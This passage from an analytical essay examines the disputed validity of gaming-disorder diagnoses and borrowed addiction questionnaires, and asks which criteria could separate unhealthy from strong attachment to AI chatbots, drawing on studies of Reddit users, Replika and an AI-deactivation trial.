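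The objection still applies to DSM-5 and to questionnaires built on its nine criteria. The WHO also reused existing criteria for gaming disorder. Musetti and colleagues cite a review that found ICD-11's descriptions of gaming disorder and gambling disorder essentially identical, with no clear justification or earlier research for applying the gambling criteria to gaming. The reviewers expected the criteria to identify most real cases but also to produce many false positives. They also saw a risk that clinicians would confuse the two disorders, because gamers also stake time and money, sometimes to win prizes.

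### Whether gaming is the cause

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that some people who play heavily also function poorly, but ask whether the gaming is the cause. For example, a man who plays all night and has stopped going to work may be depressed, and may play because gaming is the one thing that still absorbs him. In that case, his doctor should treat the depression first and see whether the gaming problem goes away. They propose that clinicians test this approach, and argue that if existing treatments are sufficient, psychiatry may not need a separate diagnosis for gaming.

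Rumpf and colleagues considered this objection a sign of clinical inexperience, since patients with one mental disorder very often have another. They compared gaming to alcohol. People may start drinking heavily to relieve depression or post-traumatic stress and become dependent. Their doctor must then treat the dependence too, sometimes before other treatment can work. There is also evidence that depressive symptoms lessen when alcohol dependence resolves. The DSM treated substance-use disorders as secondary to other conditions until 1980.

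The analogy shows that a habit can begin as a way of coping and become a disorder of its own, but not that gaming does so. As more direct evidence, Rumpf and colleagues cited a study of stressed young adults, in which those who coped by gaming had more symptoms of gaming disorder than those who used other negative coping strategies. But both sides would expect this result, because people who turn to games when stressed will agree with more statements about gaming. On the other side, Musetti and colleagues describe an analysis of 3,034 adolescents in Singapore by Ferguson, one of the original critics, and colleagues. Ferguson's team concluded that problematic gaming was easier to understand as a consequence of other disorders, notably mood disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, than as a separate condition.

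Brain studies have not settled the dispute. Musetti and colleagues report that most of these studies find similarities between gaming disorder and gambling or substance-use disorders. In one study, game cues such as images activated part of the parietal cortex in people with gaming disorder but not in people without it, even after the second group had played for a long time. This suggests that the disorder differs from the effect of playing a lot. The depressed man's doctor still could not use this finding to work out which of his problems came first.

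Supporters could also point to the impairment requirement. Király and Demetrovics stressed that hours of play alone can't justify a diagnosis, and that intense gaming without serious negative effects is high engagement. The requirement protects Nadia from a wrong diagnosis but not the depressed man, because he is impaired and plays a great deal. A clinician has to judge whether one results from the other, and a list of symptoms is little help with that.

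The critics also argued that a problem need not be a disorder. People under stress at work have a problem, and so do students who play games to avoid a course they hate, but their behaviour may be a normal reaction to difficult circumstances. This distinction mattered in the gaming debate mainly because the two sides could agree on everything about an unhappy player except whether to call the problem a disorder.

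### Who would gain and who would lose

Rumpf and colleagues supported the diagnosis by pointing to the demand for treatment. In Germany, the number of specialised services for internet-related disorders quadrupled between 2008 and 2015. In Switzerland, gaming had become a major field of work for nearly half of the addiction services, and 87% of surveyed institutions saw a need for training. A Hong Kong treatment centre recorded over 60% more requests for help with excessive gaming in 2016 than in 2015. Without a diagnosis, insurers might refuse to pay and clinicians would have less reason to learn how to treat the condition.

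These percentages don't show how many patients there were, but Saunders and colleagues give some totals. Between October 2012 and January 2017, the Hong Kong centre received 308 referrals for problematic internet use. Of these, 63% mostly involved gaming, which is fewer than four gaming cases a month. A specialist clinic in Geneva had treated nearly 200 people since 2007. These figures show that patients exist, but a clinic that starts with few patients can easily double its numbers, and publicity about a disorder may bring people in. Van Rooij and colleagues warned that patients and parents can come to believe in a disorder because they have read about it in the news.

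Van Rooij and colleagues also denied that treatment requires a diagnosis. Families see family therapists without having a "family disorder", and bereaved people and victims of sexual assault can get specialised help. Rumpf and colleagues replied that services exist for the last two groups because sudden, threatening events call for quick support, but this doesn't quite answer the case of family therapy. The argument about insurance is stronger, at least in countries where payment depends on a diagnosis, though van Rooij and colleagues observed that financial convenience could justify turning almost any social problem into an illness.

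The critics worried mainly about harm to healthy players. Aarseth and colleagues predicted stigma for millions of children, more conflict with their parents, and many false diagnoses amid a moral panic (exaggerated public alarm) about games. They pointed to "gaming-addiction camps" where children had faced military discipline and, according to some reports, abuse. Van Rooij and colleagues cited surveys in which between 1.1% and 10.9% of gamers were highly engaged but healthy. These people can look much like problem cases on current checklists.

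Király and Demetrovics thought sensational news stories caused the moral panic, and that a diagnosis might even reduce stigma by presenting the problem as an illness rather than laziness. Saunders and colleagues compared the critics' position to ignoring the harms of alcohol for fear of offending moderate drinkers. They also noted that none of the 26 scholars worked in Asia, where surveys have found the highest rates of problem gaming. Van Rooij and colleagues held that official recognition usually feeds a moral panic. They cited a South Korean law that blocked children from playing online between midnight and six in the morning, with negligible benefits and some negative effects.

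Neither side measured stigma before and after a diagnosis became official, so their predictions rest largely on analogy. Both also appealed to caution. Van Rooij and colleagues wanted to postpone the diagnosis until the evidence improved, while Rumpf and colleagues invoked the precautionary principle of public health, by which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay prevention. Which choice is cautious depends on what happens after a diagnosis. A false positive does little harm if it leads to a few sessions of talking therapy, but a great deal if it puts a child in a camp.

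Aarseth and colleagues also feared that recognition would lock research into a confirmatory approach, in which researchers assume that the disorder exists and write more questionnaires to detect it. Király and Demetrovics answered that both manuals change with new evidence, as the DSM did when it moved gambling from the impulse-control disorders to the addictions. But according to van Rooij and colleagues, the DSM-5 proposal had already led researchers to test the nine criteria in one population after another, while studies of actual patients did not improve.

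### How many players are affected

Estimates of how many people have the disorder ranged from 0.7% to 27.5% in a review of 37 surveys cited by Saunders and colleagues. In one survey of 503 Hong Kong secondary school students, nearly 16% met the criteria for probable gaming addiction. Przybylski, Weinstein and Murayama (2017) applied the DSM-5 criteria in four surveys and found a rate of less than 1%.

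Real differences between countries and age groups may explain part of this range, but the scoring rule also matters. Pontes and colleagues surveyed 3,377 Polish gamers recruited through gaming forums, and counted a criterion as met only if the person answered "very often", the highest of five options. This rule classified 31 people, or about 0.9%, as disordered gamers. If the researchers had also accepted the second-highest answer, they would have found the same number or more. A developer who publishes the share of users with unhealthy attachment must also choose which answers count, and the published share will depend heavily on that choice.

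Van Rooij and colleagues also concluded from the work of Przybylski and colleagues, which they considered unusually rigorous because it was preregistered, that the symptoms of gaming disorder alone had no direct link to health. This raises doubts about a diagnosis meant to identify harm. However, Pontes and colleagues list longitudinal studies that linked video game addiction to later depression, anxiety and poorer school results. In a European population study cited by Saunders and colleagues, people with online gaming addiction reported 7.5 days in the past year on which they could not work or carry out normal activities. The figure for depression was 4.1 days, though it comes from separate research.

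The two sets of results are compatible if the link to poor health depends on whom researchers count as cases. The European study identified cases through a diagnostic interview, whereas a questionnaire can also include people like Nadia, who have symptoms but are doing well. Including such people will weaken any link to poor health.

### Which criteria experts and data support

Castro‐Calvo, King and colleagues (2021), in *Expert appraisal of criteria for assessing gaming disorder*, asked an international group of experts to judge each criterion. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate a set of proposals separately, see how the group answered and rate them again, until they agree or it becomes clear that they won't. Musetti and colleagues report that the experts considered whether each criterion helps to distinguish problematic from healthy gaming, and whether it helps to predict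 how the condition will develop. Loss of interest in other activities was the only ICD-11 criterion on which the experts did not agree that it helps to distinguish problematic from healthy gaming. Musetti and colleagues suggest that this is because interest in other pursuits varies a good deal among people in general. For example, someone may give up playing the guitar for a game because they enjoy the game more.

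A Delphi study measures agreement among experts, but Cronbach and Meehl warned that expert judgement is itself only an indicator. Statistical studies of players partly support the experts. Musetti and colleagues describe an analysis of 2,846 young adults who played games and 746 who played competitive esports. Loss of control and continued play despite problems were most closely linked to the other symptoms, across ages, genders and styles of play. Several studies that Pontes and colleagues review found that playing to escape bad moods did not distinguish disordered players well from others, and two found the same for deception. Both are common among enthusiastic players without a disorder.

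Withdrawal and tolerance are harder to assess. The WHO left both out of its definition, yet a German study in the same review found them among the most useful signs. Pontes and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about withdrawal in their Polish sample, where endorsing both withdrawal and loss of control raised the probability of disordered gaming by 77.8%. But they had defined a disordered gamer as someone who endorsed at least five of the nine criteria, so these two symptoms already supplied two of the required five. Their result shows which symptoms tend to occur together. To learn whether withdrawal indicates a disorder, they would have needed a separate way to identify who had one. Developers can make the same mistake with attachment labels if they judge each indicator by how well it matches the total score.

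### Whether there is a natural cut-off

All these definitions divide players into those with the disorder and those without. Kliem and colleagues asked whether this division exists in nature or only in the manuals. Gaming disorder could be either present or absent, like pregnancy, or it could vary by degree, like height. If it is either present or absent, researchers could look for the score that best separates the two groups. If it varies by degree, there is no natural boundary to find, and researchers have to choose where to set the threshold.

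Kliem and colleagues used answers from 36,630 ninth-grade students in the German state of Lower Saxony, most of them 14 or 15 years old, from four surveys between 2013 and 2019. The questionnaire had two items for each DSM-5 criterion. The researchers then generated two artificial populations of 100,000 people each. Both resembled the real data in features such as how the answers correlated, but one consisted of two distinct groups and the other had only gradual differences. They ran three statistical procedures on the real answers and on repeated samples from the artificial populations. Each procedure produces a curve, and the question is which artificial curve the real one resembles more:

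index = distance from the gradual curve ÷ (distance from the gradual curve + distance from the two-group curve)

If the real curve lies one unit from the gradual curve and four units from the two-group curve, the index is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. A value below 0.5 means the real curve is closer to the gradual curve, which supports a difference of degree rather than two separate groups. The average was 0.311 for the nine DSM-5 criteria and 0.175 for the four ICD-11 criteria. It was lower for boys (0.162 and 0.046) than for girls (0.390 and 0.268), but every value was below 0.5.

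This weakens an argument that Saunders and colleagues made for the diagnosis. They cited studies that used latent class analysis, which groups people by their pattern of answers, and treated the problem group that emerged as further evidence that the disorder exists. Kliem and colleagues point out that such techniques often presuppose that groups exist. A program set to sort people into three classes by height would produce a tall class even though height varies continuously.

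The German result comes from self-reports on one questionnaire, in one age group and one state, and only 41.4% of the students responded to the last survey. The smallest group the researchers simulated made up 2.5% of the population. If the true share of disordered players is below 1%, as Przybylski and colleagues' surveys suggest, the researchers might have missed a small distinct group.

A condition that varies by degree can still be a serious illness. Blood pressure has no natural gap between normal and high, and doctors set the threshold by looking at who goes on to have heart attacks and strokes. Kliem and colleagues recommend the same approach for gaming, with thresholds based on outside criteria such as truancy or inability to work. If attachment to AI also varies by degree, developers will have to decide how much harm, and how high a risk of it, justifies a different response, because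 sorting more conversations, however carefully, will not show them where unhealthy attachment begins.

### Where the diagnosis stands

At the end of 2025, gaming disorder was a formal diagnosis in ICD-11, while internet gaming disorder was still a condition for further study in DSM-5. The WHO was developing new screening and diagnostic tools, and researchers had not agreed on common measures. *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* reports that definitions and screening tools differed so much that studies were hard to compare. Most of the evidence still came from one-time surveys, which can't show whether gaming causes harm or results from it. Supporters had hoped that a diagnosis would improve research by giving everyone a common starting point, but so far it has done so only partly.

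How long the condition lasts in any one person is also uncertain. Musetti and colleagues describe a study in which researchers assessed players for gaming disorder twice, a year apart. The number of cases hardly changed, but the diagnosis had changed for 60.4% of the participants who had received one. Loss of interest and loss of control were the least stable criteria. The researchers thought that the many mild cases in their sample might explain this, since mild conditions often come and go. A survey could therefore find the same rate two years in a row even if many of the people diagnosed were different, and a clinician who relied on last year's diagnosis would often be wrong.

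## How borrowed symptom checklists turn ordinary behaviour into disorder

Gaming is only one of many everyday activities that researchers have proposed as addictions. In *The Pitfalls of Recycling Substance-Use Disorder Criteria to Diagnose Behavioral Addictions*, Flayelle, Schimmenti and colleagues list others, including studying, dancing, tanning, taking selfies, using Tinder and being in love. They doubt that many of these matter clinically, and they blame the proposals on the confirmatory approach to research, which Aarseth and colleagues feared a gaming diagnosis would entrench. A developer who bases an attachment label on an existing questionnaire may also adopt the faults of this approach.

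### Three steps to a new addiction

Billieux, Schimmenti and colleagues (2015) warned in *Are we overpathologizing everyday life?* that the confirmatory approach could produce an unlimited list of new addictions. Flayelle and colleagues describe its three steps. Researchers first notice that some people do something a great deal and show a few signs of addiction, such as trouble stopping, and from then on assume the behaviour is an addiction. They then reword the symptoms of substance addiction to fit the behaviour. Finally, they survey people once and check whether high scorers also have known risk factors for addiction to drugs or alcohol. If so, they usually conclude that the behaviour needs clinical attention.

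The reworded symptoms are most often the six that *The evolution of the 'components model of addiction'* (Griffiths, 2019) requires for any addiction: salience (the activity dominates a person's life), mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and relapse.

Petra, a hypothetical psychologist, hears that some students talk to a chatbot every night and assumes they have a disorder. She writes statements such as "I think about my next conversation with the chatbot" and "I feel restless when I can't use it", gives them to 500 students, and finds that the high scorers are more depressed than the rest. She would find the same thing if depressed students talked to the chatbot because it cheered them up a little. She never asks whether the high scorers are failing courses or losing friends. Nothing in her study could have proved her assumption wrong.

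Rewording a symptom can also change its meaning. For a heroin user, tolerance means needing a larger dose to get the same effect. Flayelle and colleagues quote one researcher who redefined it for the internet as needing better equipment, more software or more hours of use, and another who included replacing a phone with a newer model. By that standard, a photographer's purchase of a better lens would also count as tolerance.

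The people surveyed may spend little time on the activity. In a study to validate a scale for addiction to mukhbang (broadcasts in which someone eats large amounts of food on camera), 43.2% of participants did not watch daily and another 41.9% watched for less than an hour a day. Such a sample can show how casual viewers answer the questions, but few people in it could have the proposed disorder.

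### A questionnaire for addiction to friends

In *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, Satchell, Fido and colleagues satirised the borrowing of symptom checklists. They took the items of four published social media scales and replaced "Facebook" or "social media" with spending time with friends. One of the four scales had itself been adapted from a scale for alcohol craving, so some items had now been adapted twice, from alcohol to social media and then to friendship. The finished questionnaire had 37 statements, which people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

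The researchers recruited an opportunity sample (whoever was available and willing) through 11 British universities. Of the 807 people who completed the first survey, 640 were women, and the average age was 28. The advertisement asked people with a diagnosed mental health condition, other than depression or anxiety, not to take part.

Satchell and colleagues borrowed their scoring rule from a Facebook addiction scale that other researchers had cited more than a thousand times. The rule counts a person as addicted if they score 3 or higher on more than half of the items, which for the new questionnaire meant at least 19 of the 37. A score of 3 stood for "neither agree nor disagree", so people could qualify without agreeing with anything. The rule classified 558 people, or 69% of the sample, as addicted to their friends.

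A stricter rule from the same source requires a score of 3 or higher on every item, and only five people (0.62%) met it. The two rules gave rates more than a hundred times apart from the same answers. Since the sample was neither random nor representative, we can't generalise either rate to the British public. But the study was only meant to test how the procedure would classify people who were presumably doing fine, and the looser rule classified most of them as addicts.

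### Why good statistics cannot rescue the scale

The friend questionnaire did well on many of the tests researchers use to defend an addiction scale. Its items fell into three groups, all with high internal consistency (0.91, 0.83 and 0.83 out of a maximum of 1). When 313 people answered again four weeks later, their earlier and later scores correlated between 0.72 and 0.86. The questionnaire was measuring something stable, presumably how much people like and rely on their friends.

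High internal consistency is also easier to achieve than it sounds. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. If the items vary by about the same amount, it is approximately

α = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. With r at a modest 0.3, five items give an alpha of 0.68 and twenty items give 0.90. The largest group in the friend questionnaire had 20 items, so an average correlation of about 0.34 would be enough to produce its alpha of 0.91. A researcher can raise alpha by adding more statements of the same kind, whatever those statements are about.

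Factor analysis has a similar limit. It finds groups of items that people tend to answer alike, but researchers choose what to call them. Satchell and colleagues had planned to accept a single group if it fitted the data. It did not, so they settled on three, which they named social rumination, life disruption and affective reactions. A later test on the whole sample met the accepted standards of fit. The item most closely tied to social rumination was about liking to catch up with friends and keep them updated. "Rumination" sounds unhealthy, but the statistical results would have been identical if the group had been called "friendliness".

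Addiction researchers often point to a correlation between their scale and depression. Satchell and colleagues measured neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and other unpleasant feelings, rather than depression. It correlated 0.34 with the affective reactions group. One item in that group is about spending time with friends to reduce guilt, anxiety, helplessness and depression. Someone who seldom has these feelings has little reason to agree, so the wording contributes to the correlation. The same would happen with a chatbot item about using the assistant to relieve low mood.

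Even if we removed such items, a correlation with depression would leave open which came first, as it did with gaming. The correlation also wouldn't be unique to addiction, because depressed people may look for comfort in friends, books or prayer, and a questionnaire about any of these could show the same result.

Adding up the answers makes the problem worse, because the total does not show which items a person endorsed. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) criticises this practice in the dominant questionnaires for problematic social media use, which combine criteria borrowed from substance addiction into one score. Researchers use that score to classify individuals and to estimate how common problematic use is.

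### Core and peripheral criteria

In *Distinguishing addiction and high engagement in the context of online game playing*, Charlton and Danforth (2007) tried to separate the criteria that suggest addiction from those that also fit enthusiasm. They surveyed 442 players of Asheron's Call, a multiplayer online fantasy game, and factor analysis divided the criteria into two groups.

Charlton and Danforth called three criteria peripheral: cognitive salience (thinking about the game more and more), tolerance (spending more and more time on it) and euphoria (getting a buzz from playing). They took these as signs of high engagement, which they considered healthy. The core criteria were conflict with other people or within oneself, withdrawal symptoms, relapse after an attempt to stop, and behavioural salience, which means that the need to play dominates the person's life. Harm is not a separate criterion,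 although conflict covers some of it.

Peripheral criteria can still be early signs of addiction. The pattern of answers suggested that players meet them before the core criteria, so a keen player and a future addict might look the same at first. Players who met all the core criteria also played for significantly more hours a week than those who met only the peripheral ones. But Charlton and Danforth did not follow players over time, and many keen players may never become addicted.

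Their division rests on factor analysis, which cannot by itself show that one group of items is pathological. Charlton and Danforth acknowledged in *Validating the distinction between computer addiction and engagement* that they needed other evidence, so they surveyed another 388 players of the same game and compared both groups of items with personality. Traits such as low emotional stability and low agreeableness predicted 20% of the variation in addiction scores but only about 2% in engagement scores. The two groups of items therefore measure different things. The result is weaker evidence that the addiction items measure a disorder, just as the correlation with neuroticism did not make the friend questionnaire valid. They also cite an older finding that students who were highly engaged with computers did better in their computing course, which is closer to the evidence we would want because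 it concerns how people were doing.

The answers about friends show a similar division. Participants gave their highest ratings, 3.88 on average, to the statements that their friends know a lot about them and that they often think about times spent with friends. Some of their lowest ratings were for statements about damage, with averages of 1.97 for a negative effect on work or studies and 1.83 for arguments with others over time spent with friends. Because the social rumination group has 20 items and the lenient rule requires 19, a student could count as addicted while strongly denying that friends had disrupted anything.

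Withdrawal is harder to transfer from games to relationships. It is one of the core criteria for addiction to the game Asheron's Call, but distress at separation is part of any affectional bond. The friend questionnaire has several items about it, and participants' average answer was 2.94, almost exactly the midpoint, when asked whether the thought of not being able to see their friends distressed them. Conflict and relapse are better candidates for an attachment label, since ordinary affection does not by itself make people neglect their work or repeatedly try and fail to stop.

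### Griffiths's defence

Griffiths accepts the distinction between enthusiasm and addiction, writing in 2005 that "healthy enthusiasms add to life whereas addictions take away from it", but denies that it counts against his model. His definition of salience includes cravings and deteriorating social behaviour as well as thinking about the activity. He blames the questionnaires, many of which omit the negative part of a component when turning it into an item. He also requires all six components for addiction and rules it out if there are no negative consequences.

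This answers part of the satire well. The 69% came from a rule that requires only slightly more than half of the items, whereas almost nobody met the rule closest to his own requirement. He also has a point when he objects to critics who would exclude any behaviour that people use to cope or that results from another disorder. Rumpf and colleagues made a similar point about alcohol.

Griffiths defends the confirmatory approach mainly by arguing that there is little point in calling behaviours addictions unless they have something in common. He expects every addiction to have its own peculiarities, such as chasing losses in gambling, but thinks shared criteria will unify the field. This is a reasonable argument about how to use the word "addiction", but it does not show that any particular habit is an addiction. Someone who starts by looking for similarities will usually find a few.

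His defence also casts doubt on many published questionnaires that cite his model. If their items omit the negative part of each component, their scores do not measure addiction in his sense. Griffiths says that he co-wrote almost all the papers his critics cite as examples of doubtful addictions. Developers therefore need to check the exact wording of each item and the scoring rule, because they cannot infer either from the name of the underlying model.

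### A spouse, a diary and a therapist

We can test an item's wording by changing what the item is about, as the table does with three chatbot items. The first and third are adapted from the friend questionnaire, and the second is a shortened item from the AI Dependence Scale, which Milton and colleagues gave to young adults.

| Chatbot | Spouse | Diary | Therapist |
|---|---|---|---|
| I often think about the chatbot when I'm not using it | I often think about my wife when we're apart | I often think about my diary when I'm not writing in it | I often think about my therapist between sessions |
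| I feel anxious or upset when I can't use the chatbot | I feel anxious or upset when I can't talk to my wife | I feel anxious or upset when I can't write in my diary | I feel anxious or upset when I can't see my therapist |
| I have spent so much time with the chatbot that my work or studies have suffered | I have spent so much time with my wife that my work or studies have suffered | I have spent so much time on my diary that my work or studies have suffered | I have spent so much time with my therapist that my work or studies have suffered |

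The first item, thinking about someone or something when away from them, no longer looks like a symptom in any of these cases. A husband who never thinks about his wife when she is away has more reason to worry than one who does. A diarist who thinks about the diary during the day may be planning what to write. Clients often think about their therapist between appointments because they are trying to apply what they discussed.

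Whether the second item indicates a problem depends on how bad the feeling is and what prevented contact. A man whose wife doesn't answer her phone during a storm has good reason to be upset. Most people would be only mildly annoyed to miss a weekend of writing in their diary, but a diarist who can't sleep without writing may have a problem. A client may be upset because the therapist cancelled in a bad week, or because they can't get through any week without an appointment. The item doesn't distinguish between these two cases, though the therapist would want to know which applies.

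Agreeing with the third item still looks like a sign that someone may need help, whatever the relationship, but a clinician has to find out why their work suffered. The man may have missed work because his wife was having chemotherapy, and the diarist may be avoiding an essay she is afraid to start. A client with one appointment a week is unlikely to lose much work time to it, so agreement would more likely mean that something else is wrong or that the client misread the question.

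This test has limits because the same words can mean different things about different objects. "I have one every morning before work" is harmless when said of coffee and worrying when said of whisky. Unlike a spouse, a chatbot is available all night, never needs anything in return, and belongs to a company that may earn more if people use it longer. Such differences could make an item that means little about a spouse a warning sign with a chatbot, but researchers would need evidence about chatbot users to show this. Satchell and colleagues call for similar research in their own field, on how social media use differs from socialising offline.

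### The objection to "ChatGPT addiction"

In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) extended this criticism to chatbots, reviewing earlier work on the supposed addiction and questioning whether the construct was justified. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) disagree with this view in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. They report that critics of the construct see too little evidence that people suffer negative consequences or functional impairment. Several teams had already written scales to measure dependence on chatbots, but another scale would not supply evidence of harm unless researchers compared its scores with how people were doing at work, at school or with their families.

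The Romanian newspaper Bursa, in *Study: AI chatbots are not addictive* (2025), reported that the researchers had categorically refuted the idea of addiction to AI. That claim is too strong, because if nobody has properly checked whether heavy users are impaired, we don't know whether they are. Research on other addictive behaviours has a similar gap. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions*, a review that favours treating addictive behaviours together, acknowledges that the field lacks rigorous studies that follow people over time to see whether their condition lasts and impairs them. It cites a five-year study in which excessive involvement in several behaviours was often temporary.

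Billieux, Flayelle and colleagues had already outlined an alternative to the confirmatory approach. They would first interview people who are highly engaged in an activity and people whose lives it has damaged, to learn what is specific to that activity. They would then require clear impairment before calling anything a disorder. They also want clinicians to look for the psychological process behind the behaviour, such as avoiding painful memories or seeking reassurance, since the same behaviour can have different causes. This takes longer than a survey, but it gives the researcher evidence about harm, which Petra never collected.

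### People who call themselves addicted

Shen and colleagues studied Reddit posts and comments about addiction to AI chatbots instead of giving people a checklist. They searched 14 forums for entries written between the release of ChatGPT and the end of April 2025. They used a language model to help find the most relevant ones, which one researcher then screened by hand, leaving 794. Three coders sorted these by theme and decided to analyse only the 334 in which people described their own addiction.

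The coders assigned 125 entries to the Escapist Roleplay type, where users became immersed in invented worlds and characters, often in preference to their own lives. Another 86 fitted the Pseudosocial Companion type, where users formed strong emotional ties to a chatbot as a partner, friend or source of comfort. Only 13 fitted the third type, Epistemic Rabbit Hole, which concerns the pursuit of knowledge. The researchers attribute much of the appeal of all three to what they call the AI Genie phenomenon, in which a chatbot gives users exactly what they want for almost no effort.

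Some of the accounts describe serious trouble. One person spent whole days entering prompts and reading the stories they produced, and neglected schoolwork. Another reinstalled the app every time they deleted it, had chest pain when they did anything else, and found relief only in chatting. A third sometimes cried over the time they had spent on something imaginary, and ended up lonely again. Owen, the invented user who role-plays until four in the morning, resembles these people.

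Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned at least one symptom. The most common was salience, in 109 entries, followed by conflict with other activities (63), difficulty managing emotions (47), relapse (45) and withdrawal (38). Conflict and relapse are core criteria, and the writers mentioned them without being prompted by a questionnaire, which is better evidence of a problem than a neutral answer on a five-point scale.

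Shen and colleagues also conclude that the symptoms match Griffiths's model, but their method made this likely. They used his definition of addiction to decide which search results were relevant, and his components to guide their coding of symptoms. Even so, their table of symptoms omits tolerance, one of the six components Griffiths requires, so the published counts do not identify anyone who meets his definition. Some of the forum posters may still meet it, since they had no reason to mention every symptom.

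Shen and colleagues cite similar evidence about teenagers from Namvarpour and colleagues, who studied posts on the forum for Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Most had started using the app for emotional support or creative expression. Shen and colleagues cite this study, among other earlier sources, for relapse, withdrawal and conflict with other activities. They also note that researchers have linked other technology addictions to sleep problems, so it would be useful to ask young chatbot users directly about their sleep.

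### What forum posts can and cannot show

Posts like these show that some people feel unable to control their chatbot use and believe it is damaging their lives. They can also reveal problems that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire. For instance, a developer who looked only for declarations of love would miss many people in the largest of the three groups, who are absorbed in stories. Because the posts are detailed, researchers can also learn which app features the writers find hard to resist, such as endless customisation or constant agreement.

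We can't tell from the posts how common any of this is. The researchers searched for addiction, so everyone in the final sample claimed to be addicted, and we don't know how many other people used the same apps without trouble. Although 63 of the 197 entries mention conflict, we can't conclude that a third of addicted users experience it, since a person who neglects their work may not write about it. Selecting comments by popularity may also have favoured dramatic stories. Nobody interviewed the writers or checked their school results.

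The writers may also have learned the vocabulary of addiction from the forums. One described a dream in which they had "relapsed" and lost their "streak" of days without AI chatbots. The distress in such a post may be genuine, but we cannot tell from it whether a clinician would recognise an addiction.

Cause and effect are uncertain too. In 22 of the Escapist Roleplay entries, users reported maladaptive daydreaming, meaning fantasies so absorbing that they interfere with everyday life. One said the daydreaming had long been a problem and the app had made it far more intense. If that is right, the chatbot worsened an existing difficulty, and treatment would need to deal with both. Shen and colleagues present their results as evidence that chatbot addiction exists as a distinct phenomenon. The accounts are better evidence that a problem exists than that it is distinct, because they don't show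 how these people would have fared without chatbots.

### Whether to wait for proof

Shen and colleagues agree that researchers should avoid treating everyday behaviour as illness, but argue that leaving real problems undiagnosed also hurts people. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) compares chatbot companies to drug dealers who give out free samples, and points out that drugs destroy some users' lives while many others take them without becoming addicted. The analogy is loaded, but it is right that some users can be seriously harmed even if most are fine. An average over a large survey could easily hide that small group.

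The person who keeps reinstalling the app needs help now, and telling them that the construct lacks validation would help little. But people can get help without a diagnosis, as van Rooij and colleagues argued about gaming. A counsellor can ask what the person is missing at school, what happens just before they open the app, and what has helped when they tried to stop before. Shen and colleagues found that users' opinions of what helped differed by type. For example, finding a substitute activity seemed more promising for Escapist Roleplay.

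A hasty diagnosis can also send someone to the wrong treatment. Flayelle and colleagues describe a young woman who appeared to be addicted to her mobile phone. She could not control her use, and it was harming her work and relationships, so she would have met even a strict requirement for impairment. Clinicians examined why she used the phone and found that she was repeatedly trying to reach her boyfriend for reassurance when she was distressed. A programme to reduce her phone use would have suited her poorly, and the clinicians thought she was more likely to benefit from therapy for her dependence on the relationship.

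## Which criteria could separate unhealthy attachment from strong attachment

Two people can be equally attached to a chatbot even though only one is worse off for it. Seven candidate criteria for telling them apart recur in the questionnaires and clinical definitions: hours of use, distress when the AI is unavailable, preference for the AI over people, exclusivity, impaired control, functional impairment, and the person's own judgement that the attachment is bad for them. We can test each criterion by looking for someone with a healthy attachment who meets it and someone with an unhealthy attachment who does not.

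### Hours of use and distress

Hours of use are the easiest criterion to measure, and they matter because time spent with a chatbot is no longer available for sleep, work or friends, but they are a poor test of unhealthy attachment. A programmer who works with an assistant all day would exceed almost any threshold without being attached to it. The same threshold would miss a woman who talks to her companion chatbot for ten minutes each morning but can't leave the house until it has told her that nothing terrible will happen. Frequent thoughts about the activity and tolerance often accompany heavy use, but they are no better as criteria. Charlton and Danforth classed both as peripheral, and *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* concludes that neither indicates a problem.

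Distress during an outage is also weak evidence of unhealthy attachment, because people feel distress at separation in every affectional bond, and Joyce would meet this criterion too. Distress also depends on what users think has happened. *"Death" of a Chatbot* analysed online communities of companion users and found that users' reactions to an ending varied with how final it seemed, how human they considered the companion, and how they attributed agency. Two equally dependent people may therefore react differently to the same outage, and a dependent user whose app has never failed may have shown no distress at all.

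### Preference and exclusivity

Preferring AI to people is worrying because the AI may replace human company, but preferring it for some purposes is often harmless. For example, a man with an embarrassing rash may be more willing to describe it to a chatbot than to his brother, and a nurse who gets home at four in the morning may talk to a chatbot because she doesn't want to wake her friends.

Even a general preference is hard to interpret. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 participants from Reddit forums for the survey in which users rated Replika above a close friend. These users also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, and the researchers suggest that they may be more reclusive than most people. Their high ratings for Replika may partly reflect limited human company.

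People can also lose human contact without preferring a chatbot's company. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Of these users, 84.4% named productivity as their most frequent use of AI. Compared with the one-day group, those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely (regression coefficient −0.10), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Participants wrote that they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. The effect on loneliness was still present two weeks after they resumed using AI. A developer who wants to prevent this loss of contact would need to look well beyond users who are fond of their assistant.

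Exclusivity can mean that a user treats one companion as irreplaceable, or that the user has nobody else to turn to. Irreplaceability is part of Ainsworth's definition of an affectional bond, and most happily married people feel it. Having only one source of comfort is more worrying, because a company can change or withdraw the product overnight. Still, a gay teenager in a hostile town who confides only in a chatbot may be making a sensible choice for now. An exclusivity criterion would also miss Owen, who is failing his courses but spreads his attention over dozens of characters.

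### Impaired control and functional impairment

Impaired control is a stronger candidate because it doesn't depend on an outsider's idea of how people ought to live. Someone who has decided to stop and can't is acting against their own wishes. But we also need to know why they wanted to stop. Ingrid might read an alarming article, resolve to give up her evening chats about the garden, and resume them within a week because she enjoys them. She has failed to give up something that does her no harm.

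Some people never try to stop using an AI companion. Desmond, a hypothetical retired man, has dropped his friends one by one because his companion is more agreeable. He has never felt that he lost control, and he may be right.

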